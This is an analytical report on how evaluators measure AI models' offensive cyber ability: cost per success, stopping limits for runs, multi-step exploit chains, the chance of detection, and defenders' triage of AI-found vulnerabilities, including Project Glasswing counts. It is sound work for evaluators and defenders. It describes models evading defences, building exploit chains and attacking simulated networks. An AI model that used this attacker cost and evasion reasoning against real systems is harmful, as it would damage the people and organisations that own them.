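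### Tasks that no run has solved

If no run succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite. Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely limit of the model's capability, but it wants evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping, including on tools and human help. Failure after spending $10,000 is stronger evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

If n attempts at c dollars each all fail, the 3/n bound puts p below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The expected cost per success is then at least about n × c ÷ 3, or a third of the total spending. After $10,000 of failures, an evaluator can say that a success probably costs more than about $3,300. After twenty failed runs at ten cents each, they can rule out only a cost below about 70 cents, so zero successes on a small budget are weak evidence of a limit.

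Averages over several tasks can leave out money spent on challenges the model never solved. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, gives average costs per success from Irregular's tests: $10.80 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for evading detection. These averages cover only the challenges that the model solved at least once. They help estimate what an attacker would pay to repeat those successes, but not what it would cost to solve a new challenge of the same kind.

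### Where to stop each run

An attacker also has to decide when to give up on a run. If the limit is very low, almost every run stops before it can succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually the cost rises again, because extra money mostly goes on runs that have already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their tests. They suggest calculating the cost at several limits to find the lowest one, since an evaluator who uses only one limit may overestimate what an attacker would pay.

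Irregular's network example may overstate the cost for this reason. The average run cost $40.18, but a successful one cost $7.15. If successes generally come that early, an attacker who stopped every run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, instead of $965. There were too few successes to tell whether this pattern holds.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, show the trade-off with more data. They gave each model three runs at each of 39 hacking puzzles and limited the cost of each run. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 86.4% of its runs with a limit of $2.10. A limit of $0.80 would have cut the success rate to 76.1% and the total bill from $49 to $30. The cost per successful run was about $0.48 at the higher limit and would have been about $0.34 at the lower one. (Their own figures are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three rounds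 by the number of puzzles solved in an average round.) The additional successes at the higher limit cost about $1.50 each. An attacker who can use a solution to any of the puzzles should choose the lower limit, but one who wants to solve a particular hard puzzle may need the higher one.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success in the same comparison, even though it succeeded in only 9.4% of its runs. It refused 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused every run, so it had no cost per success. Neither result shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. A cost per success is hard to interpret without the share of tasks solved and the number of refusals.

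### When prices fall

If the price of each token falls by 90%, so does the expected cost per success, even though the model is the same. An attacker with a fixed budget also becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose p, the success rate per run, is 0.1% and the attacker has $100. Their chance of at least one success is about 10% at $1 a run and 63% at ten cents a run. A test that reports only p would show no change.

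A developer's judgement that a model is safe to release can become outdated when computation gets cheaper, even if the model doesn't change. Irregular imagines an attack whose cost falls from $100,000 to $1,000 for this reason alone, and argues that evaluators should count the drop as a real increase in danger. It suggests repeating the tests regularly, or reporting token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can apply current prices.

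Newer models can also use fewer tokens for the same job. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens per successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70.2% across four generations of Claude models. They estimate that the same computing budget would produce about 3.4 times as many exploits as it would have six months earlier.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, succeeded in 55.8% of its runs and wrote an average of 241,500 tokens per run. GPT-6 Astra, at a medium setting, succeeded in 72.2% and averaged 34,200 tokens. Dividing tokens by success rate gives about 433,000 tokens per success for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47,000 for GPT-6 Astra, a ninefold difference that is much larger than the difference in their success rates. The difference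 in dollars may be larger or smaller, because prices per token vary between models and these counts leave out the text that the models read.

A weaker model can be better value for an attacker. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded about as often with a $2.10 limit as DeepSeek V4 Flash would have with an $0.80 limit, but it cost three times as much per success. Someone who needs a task done correctly every time may choose differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compared eighteen models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at about 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When the researchers instead divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it completed in all 20 runs, GPT-6 Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third.

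Cheap retries can make up for poor reliability, but only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with lower reliability. On a short task, an attacker could compensate by running the model more often. But GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage scenarios, so there is no evidence that more runs would help an attacker complete one.

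### A fixed budget instead of a fixed number of runs

An evaluator can also start from a budget and ask how much an attacker could achieve with it. Wei and colleagues did this in 2025 with a budget of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. They assumed the attacker could rerun and modify the agent, but could not use a stronger model or bring in expert knowledge, and learned only from the results of the agent's own attempts. Excluding outside help made it easier to attribute any gain to the model. The researchers chose a very small budget to show how little an attacker would need.

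The test used 36 puzzles from InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a hacking competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them in a single run. The best use of the budget raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%, for less than $36 of computing.

Where an attacker could reset the target and try again, Wei and colleagues measured the improved result by pass@k but the baseline by pass@1, so some of the gain may come from having more tries. That comparison is reasonable for estimating what $36 can buy, but it does not mean that each run became 40% better. They found that the gains were greatest where the attacker could reset the target, as with a program on the attacker's own computer, and smaller where a failed attempt left a lasting change, such as a locked account.

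The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of danger, because newer models can do more with a large budget. AISI found that models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allowed. An average run under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so $36 would pay for only three or four. The method remains more useful than the result because newer models benefit from longer runs as well as more runs. A budget in dollars covers both, so it measures an attacker's resources better than the number of runs alone.

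### What an attacker would really pay

An evaluator's costs are only a rough guide to an attacker's. Irregular points out that a skilled group may have better tools and pay less per run, while a beginner who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup may pay more. It therefore recommends a safety margin.

An evaluator's figure for the cost of an exploit leaves out some expenses. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three leading models of 2025 attacked ten websites with flaws modelled on real ones. They solved nine of the ten challenges, each at an expected cost of no more than $10 in model use. That figure excludes the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to work with it. When the agents had to search a whole group of sites without a specific target, they solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as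 much.

These costs can still look small next to the alternatives. Companies had paid rewards of $2,000 to $27,500 for the real flaws behind most of the challenges. To interpret a figure like $965, Erol and colleagues suggest comparing a model's cost with the price of a human expert. That figure would be alarming if a human attacker charged $20,000 for the same work, but much less so if they charged $500. People are sometimes faster. When Wiz used an agent to investigate a real break-in, the agent worked for about an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding how the attacker got in. A human investigator who searched more widely found the entry point in about five minutes.

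Most test targets also have no one defending them. OpenAI notes that its simulated networks lack the monitoring and active defences that could stop an attack, and contain fewer distractions than a real network. An attacker facing these obstacles would probably need more runs and might have to carry out each one more carefully, which would raise the cost per success.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark addresses part of this problem. It uses real phones, databases and other systems with many of their normal protections in place, and does not tell the model where to look for a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular plans to add challenges in which the model must also avoid triggering alarms. GPT-6 Astra's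 successful runs were much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token, but this comparison omits the cost of failed runs, which an attacker would also have to pay.

### From a vulnerability to an exploit

The cost per success also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. A vulnerability may be in code that never runs on the attacker's target or that the attacker's input cannot reach.

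Cheng and colleagues tested models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives a model a known vulnerability, an input that triggers it, and two hours to build a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 of 898 tasks (about 17%), and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15. On another benchmark, ExploitBench, every model could at least reach or trigger flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic had earlier found much the same with Firefox. But under ExploitBench's standard setup, only Mythos Preview gained full control of that part of Chrome.

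An attacker looking for new vulnerabilities has to find one and then produce a working exploit for it. Suppose a model finds a vulnerability in 10% of its runs, and a further run that starts from this vulnerability produces a working exploit 20% of the time. The chance of getting a working exploit from one run at each stage is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%.

The expected cost also depends on whether retrying the second stage helps. Suppose every run costs $1 and the attacker has a reliable checker for each stage. If each exploit run has an independent 20% chance against any vulnerability, the attacker pays an average of $10 to find a vulnerability and $5 to exploit it, for a total of $15. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), a paper on using models to design new models, gives the general rule that the expected costs of the stages add when each stage can be retried separately.

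The 20% may instead mean that the model can exploit one in five vulnerabilities every time and the rest never. Trying again on the same vulnerability is then useless. The attacker has to try five vulnerabilities on average, paying $10 to find each one and $1 to attempt the exploit, for a total of $55. The success rate at each stage is the same in both cases, but a working exploit costs almost four times as much in the second.

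Real attacks may have further stages. In the FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and built an exploit that ran its own code there. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary installation would also need a way out of the sandbox. If the model could find one only 10% of the time, the 2% chance in the example would fall to 0.2%.

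## When an attacker needs more than one success or gets few tries

One flaw is sometimes enough for a complete attack. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, let attackers read other users' private information from many websites. Lohn explains that those sites gave users direct access to servers that also held other people's data, so an attacker had few other defences to get past. A better-protected target has several layers of defence, so an attacker might have to get past a firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus, and then send data out without a monitoring system noticing. A mistake at any step can end the attack.

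### Chains of exploits

Modern software often forces an attacker to use several exploits in a row. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches hacking skills, describes a typical chain with four links. A memory flaw gives the attacker control of a program, and another exploit gets them out of its sandbox. They then need a way into the kernel (the core of the operating system) and a way to stay there after a restart. The attack fails if any link fails.

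Suppose an attacker makes one run at each of four links, and each run has an independent 20% chance of producing a working exploit. The chance that all four runs succeed is 0.2⁴, or 0.16% (one in 625).

The number of runs an attacker needs depends on whether a failure means starting the chain again. If it does, they need 780 runs on average. One run in five succeeds at each link, so 625 runs at the first link lead to 125 at the second, 25 at the third and 5 at the fourth. If they can keep each working exploit and retry only the next link, they need an average of five runs per link, or 20 in total. With exactly 20 runs, an attacker who keeps their progress has a 59% chance of completing the chain, compared with about 2% for one who has to start again after each failure.

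Attackers can usually keep their progress when they work on their own copy of the software. On someone else's network, a failed exploit may crash the program that let them in and force them to start over. The finished exploits also have to work together in the same attack. If each of four exploits works 90% of the time, all four work 66% of the time, by the same multiplication as all-k success.

Most of the attacker's runs go to the hardest link. If three links have a 50% success rate and the fourth has 1%, an attacker who retries each link separately needs 106 runs on average, 100 of them at the fourth link. The average success rate over the four links is about 38%, and assuming that rate at every link would give an estimate of only 11 runs. If the model can never complete one of the links, no number of runs will complete the chain.

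Multiplying the links' success rates can also underestimate an attacker's chance of completing the whole chain. A company that never updates its computers probably has old flaws at every layer, so an attacker who gets through one layer there has a better than average chance of getting through the next.

The best models can already build some chains. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. In a separate test, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full administrator access. But in Irregular's tests, the model failed against every fully hardened target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* stresses that these were different evaluations. The results therefore do not contradict each other, but they show how much a model's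 measured success depends on which hardened system the evaluator picks.

### Breaking one link

PentesterLab concludes that a defender only has to break one link, because the attacker needs the whole chain. A defender can search the sandbox one week and the kernel boundary the next, and fix whatever looks weak without first proving that anyone could exploit it. An attacker who wants a reliable chain then has to keep repairing it as the software changes.

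The pass@k formula now works in the defender's favour. If an attack relies on a chain of four flaws, and the defender has a 30% chance of finding and fixing each one, the chance of breaking the chain is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

This assumes that the attacker has no replacement for a broken link. If every link has two interchangeable flaws, the defender has to fix both at some link to stop the attack. The chance of doing that at any given link is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the chance of doing it at one or more of the four links is only 31%. Each fix therefore helps the defender much less when a program has many exploitable flaws in each layer. The argument does not apply to an attack like Heartbleed, which needs only one flaw.

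A fix also has to be installed on the target before it can stop an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to run code outside a sandbox. The model looked through the software's public development history and noticed a bug fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version did not have the fix yet. The model guessed that the bug might be a security flaw, started its analysis there and eventually built a working exploit chain.

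PentesterLab also expects defenders to have better models. Teams that sell exploits work in secrecy, often on networks with no internet connection, so they have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best of these performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but many fixes take longer. Five months into Project Glasswing, fewer than 1% of the findings had a fix.

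### When a failure can give the attacker away

So far we have counted only the money and time an attacker spends on a failed try. On a live system, a failed try may also set off an alert, and the defenders can then block the attacker or close the way in.

Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try gets the attacker caught, which ends the attack. Write S for the overall chance of success. The first try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back where they started, with the same overall chance S. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

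overall chance of success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table compares a poorly watched target, where 1% of failures lead to detection, with a closely watched one, where half do.

| Chance of success per try (p) | Overall chance when d = 1% | Overall chance when d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 95% |

If failures never lead to detection, the attacker will eventually succeed as long as p, the chance of success per try, is above zero. If every failure leads to detection, the attacker gets one try, and their chance of success is pass@1. If p is 10% and d, the chance that a failure leads to detection, is 50%, the attacker makes fewer than two tries on average and has an 18% chance of success, close to the pass@2 of 19%. Against a target like that, an evaluator learns more from pass@1, or from success within two or three tries, than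 from pass@100.

More money does not solve the problem either. An attacker working on their own computer can make up for a 1% success rate with hundreds of runs. Against the closely watched target in the table, the same attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding before being caught, whatever their budget, while an attacker whose model succeeds half the time has a 67% chance. A low expected cost per success is therefore little use to an attacker who will probably be caught first.

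Many attacks combine a stage with unlimited tries and a stage with few. Lohn points out that an attacker can look for vulnerabilities in open-source software without sending anything to the victim. With a 1% chance per run, 500 private runs are almost certain to produce an exploit. If that exploit works 80% of the time on the real target and half of the failures lead to detection, an attacker who keeps trying has an 89% chance of succeeding before being detected. To assess this attack, an evaluator would use pass@k with a large k for the private search and something close to pass@1 for the live stage. An attacker who cannot get a copy of the software, as with a company's internal web service, has to search on the live system and risks detection from the start.

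An attacker who would accept any of several victims can also move on to another after being caught. If the overall chance of success is 18% at each of ten similar companies, the chance of breaking into at least one is 87%, provided the attempts are independent. They may not be, because, as Lohn notes, defenders can quickly share the signs of a new technique, and each discovery may help them trace the attacker and disrupt the attacker's other operations.

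The formula also doesn't account for attacks that succeed and are then noticed. Someone who wants to copy one file may not mind being noticed afterward, but a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year has failed if the defenders find them the next day.

Evaluators have published little data for estimating d. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks include antivirus-style defences and honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder who touches them. The best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, or 46.3% with more concrete hints. The agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past the defences, but they also triggered honeypots, left warning signs and gave unstable results from run to run. GPT-5.5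 is no longer among the strongest models, so its success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the set-up is still useful because it records whether an agent got caught as well as whether it reached its goal.

### A 32-step attack on a network

A long attack requires many steps to succeed, and each step risks detection. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of setting off an effective alarm, an attacker whose steps all succeed still has only a 52% chance of going unnoticed.

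The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, has 32 steps. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to explore it, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take sensitive data from a protected database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an evaluator can score partial progress.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

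For an attacker who wants the data, the useful figure is the success rate of 3 in 10, not the average of 22 steps. Three of the runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average and never reach the database. Partial progress could still be worth something to a real attacker, who might sell stolen login details. A 30% success rate gives a 66% chance of at least one success in three runs by the pass@k formula, if nobody interferes between them.

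AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for the same network a month later. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished another simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had not finished.

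Small gains in reliability have a large effect over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one within the same run, so these figures are not estimates of Mythos Preview's success rate at each step.

AISI's July tests on the same network included open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The DeepSeek runs are worth buying only if some of them can get past the point where the others stall. AISI could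 not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a plan for that long.

By December, models had solved a harder network, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

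Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. At that level, pass@1 and pass@10 are nearly the same, and an attacker hardly needs retries. Irregular found a large but less complete improvement on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks, including recovery from failures along the way. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

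AISI's results don't show how these models would do against people trying to stop them. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated controls, but Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching and responding. A mistake in Zero Energy's set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

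These tests measure p in the detection formula when d is zero. Putting a success rate of 78% into the formula with d at 50% would give an overall chance of 88%, but that would probably be too optimistic for the attacker, because active defenders would also lower p by cutting off runs that were going well. But the tests gave the models no reason to avoid setting off alarms, and they might set off fewer if instructed to. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which would let it measure both effects.

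### How many AI-found vulnerabilities attackers use

Counts of real attacks avoid the artificial conditions of a test. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 publicly listed vulnerabilities to searches that used AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings by then, but only 126 had an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited one.

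Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind the count, concludes that AI is currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the developers do. Another VulnCheck figure supports this. Among the vulnerabilities VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited, the share with evidence of attacks on or before the day they were published fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. Widespread use of AI to find zero-days would probably have raised that share.

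The evidence had changed a little by September, when Google published data through August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the main figures. Google counted about 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 the year before. Exploited zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August alone. Most of the increase came from N-days, and Google suspects that attackers are using AI to study patches and published proofs of concept.

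Google regards confirmed attacks on AI-found vulnerabilities as an early sign rather than an established trend. Its main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which an AI system called Hacktron AI found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week. A count like VulnCheck's adds one for a flaw whether six groups exploit it or one group exploits it once.

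The 1.3% share also depends on how many harmless or hard-to-use flaws researchers publish. If they had published another 5,000 minor AI-found flaws and attackers had ignored them all, the share would have fallen to 0.2% with the same number of attacks. Attackers may also yet use some of the flaws published in May and June, since VulnCheck found that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its first recorded exploitation was 80 days.

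The largest gap in these counts is attackers' discoveries. When a defender finds a flaw with AI and reports it, the public record may credit the AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret, and even if someone later catches the exploit, it may show no sign that a model found the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first time the company identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

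A low share of exploited flaws is therefore good evidence that the surge in AI discoveries had not led to a matching surge in attacks by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about what a capable attacker could do. It mostly reflects flaws that defenders found and attackers chose not to use. A group that already breaks into its targets with stolen passwords has little reason to build a new exploit, even if a model could produce one for a few hundred dollars.

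## Measuring for a defender by vulnerabilities fixed within a triage budget

A defender needs people to read every finding, because any of them might describe a serious flaw, while an attacker can discard every run that fails.

The count shrinks at every step of triage, and again as developers write fixes and users install them. Suppose a search produces 1,000 findings. Removing duplicates leaves 700, of which 500 are real, and 100 of the real ones are severe. Developers fix 60 of the severe ones, and 40 of those fixes reach most users. The company that ran the search could truthfully report 1,000 findings, 500 real vulnerabilities or 40 severe vulnerabilities fixed for most users. The last figure comes closest to what a defender wants, although the value of those fixes also depends on whether attackers would have found the same bugs.

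### The triage budget

A defender's triage budget is the number of findings that the staff can check in a given period. Let F be the number of findings the model produces in that period, T the triage budget, and q the precision, which is the share of findings that are real. If the staff check findings in no particular order,

confirmed bugs per period = min(F, T) × q

where min(F, T) is the smaller of the two numbers.

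Suppose a team can check 100 findings a month, and 60% of the model's findings are real bugs. If the model produces 50 findings a month, the team confirms 30 bugs, and if it produces 100, the team confirms 60. Running the model ten times as often might produce 1,000 findings, but the team would still check 100 and confirm 60, leaving 900 unchecked. More runs can even do harm. If half of the findings now repeat earlier ones, and the team notices only after checking them, its 100 checks yield 30 different bugs instead of 60.

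Once findings exceed the triage budget, extra runs help only if they improve the choice of which findings to check. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 findings describe severe flaws. Checking 100 findings at random would turn up about five of them, while a perfect ranking would let the team check all 50 in the first month.

Repeated runs can be used to rank suspected flaws by how many runs report them. For example, a program might have 1,000 places where a flaw could be, 20 of which have one. Each run reports 60% of the real flaws and raises a false alarm at 5% of the harmless places. Three independent runs would together report about 19 real flaws and 140 harmless places. A team with time for 20 checks, picked at random from that list, would confirm two or three flaws. Two or more runs would report only about 13 of the real flaws and 7 of the harmless places, so the team could check all of these and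 confirm about 13 flaws.

Voting filters out false alarms only if they differ from run to run. If a model misreads code in the same way every time, it will report the same false alarm in all three runs, and the false alarm will pass the vote. Voting also discards rare discoveries. Only one of Anthropic's thousand or so runs over OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw, so a rule that required two runs to agree would have discarded it.

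The later steps also have limits. If the developers can fix 20 bugs a month and a team confirms 60, the queue of unfixed bugs grows by 40 a month. Hiring more people to check findings only makes the queue grow faster.

### What checking costs

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about nine cents in model fees to produce each one.

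The defender's counterpart to the expected cost per success is therefore

cost per confirmed bug = (search cost per finding + checking cost per finding) / q

In the Contrast Security example, the cost per real finding is about $60 if 60% of the findings are real and $360 if 10% are. Unlike an attacker, this defender would gain little from cheaper models, because a 90% fall in token prices would save only eight cents of the $36 spent on each finding. Better precision or faster checking would save far more.

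Half an hour may also be optimistic. Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, says each report his project receives takes hours to days. At four hours each, 3,560 findings would take more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person.

### Project Glasswing in May 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows these steps on a large scale. Besides the work of its partners on their own software, the company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its update of 22 May followed the results through several stages:

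| Stage | Findings | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessing. Of the 1,752 findings assessed, 90.6% were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the severity rating the model gave them. The lower figure is the precision for a defender who has time only for severe bugs.

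Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 findings nobody had assessed were high or critical at the same rate as the ones people had assessed. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower. These rates are also little guide to the 16,817 candidates that the model rated less severe.

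Separately, Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical bugs, of which 75 had a patch. These figures cover a different group of findings from the table, so they can't be added to it as two more rows. Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without a human check to maintainers who asked for them that way, and the 530 include the 175 of these that the model rated high or critical. That leaves at least 355 that people had assessed. Another 827 confirmed bugs were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Together these make 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the table, so some must have come from outside that group. For example, reviewers may have raised the severity of bugs that the model had rated medium.

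Fix rates also look too low when developers haven't had time to fix recent bugs. Suppose a search finds 1,000 bugs every month and developers fix each one four months later. After five months the search has found 5,000 bugs and developers have fixed 1,000, or 20%, although every bug will eventually get a fix. A proper fix rate is the share of bugs reported in one month that developers have fixed after having enough time to do so. Dividing 75 patches by 23,019 candidates gives 0.3%, but most of those candidates had never reached anyone who could patch them. Dividing by the 530 reported bugs gives 14%, which is more informative but still includes reports that had just arrived.

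The patch rate across all severities was lower still. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects, with 97 patches, or about 6%. Subtracting the high and critical bugs leaves 1,066 less severe ones with 22 patches, or about 2%. Maintainers may have been working on the worst bugs first, but most of the less severe reports had also not been checked by a person.

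### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Its policy allows maintainers 90 days before it publishes a bug, and most reports were recent. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing the fix, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Open-source maintainers also already had more security work than they could handle. A high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

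In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, found it strange that almost none of the bugs had a patch. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

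The low patch count in early June was not suspicious in itself, since many reports still had most of their 90-day period left. The complaint about missing details is harder to answer. Publishing an unpatched bug would help attackers, but without the details outsiders cannot check whether the bugs are real or severe. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger that lists a hash of each report it has sent or plans to send. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Until Anthropic publishes a report, outsiders can tell from the hash only that some report existed. Once the report is published, anyone can confirm that it matches the original.

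Companies that search their own code have fewer of these delays. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses being able to change their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. The number of fixes therefore depends on the organisation using the model as well as on the model itself.

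### The figures in November

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) published new counts for its open-source search on 2 November. Earlier ones come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis by the VulnCheck researcher who follows the project. The figures cover all severities:

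| | 26 August | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 5,008 | 6,376 | 1,368 |
| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 | 1,433 |
| Patched | 421 | 629 | 208 |

In just under ten weeks, the models produced almost nine times as many candidates as the firms reviewed. By the triage-budget formula, the search could have produced far fewer candidates without reducing the number of confirmed bugs, unless the larger pool helped Anthropic choose better ones to review. At about 20 reviews a day, the firms would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if no more arrived.

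By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, and 629 of them (12%) had a patch, up from 6% in May. The 90-day period no longer explains the missing patches for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, only 39% of the reports would have a patch, or somewhat more after removing duplicates. It is more likely that maintainers were overloaded and that they did not consider some reports worth acting on.

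Critics have often quoted a smaller number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217, and VulnCheck's September figure was 202, when the dashboard counted 421. Both VulnCheck figures come from the ledger, which EconoTimes treats as a separate count from the dashboard. The ledger's number is probably too low, because VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, although an entry doesn't always mean a fix exists. Neither count measures whether users have installed the fixes. Anthropic counts a bug as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and notes that this doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it.

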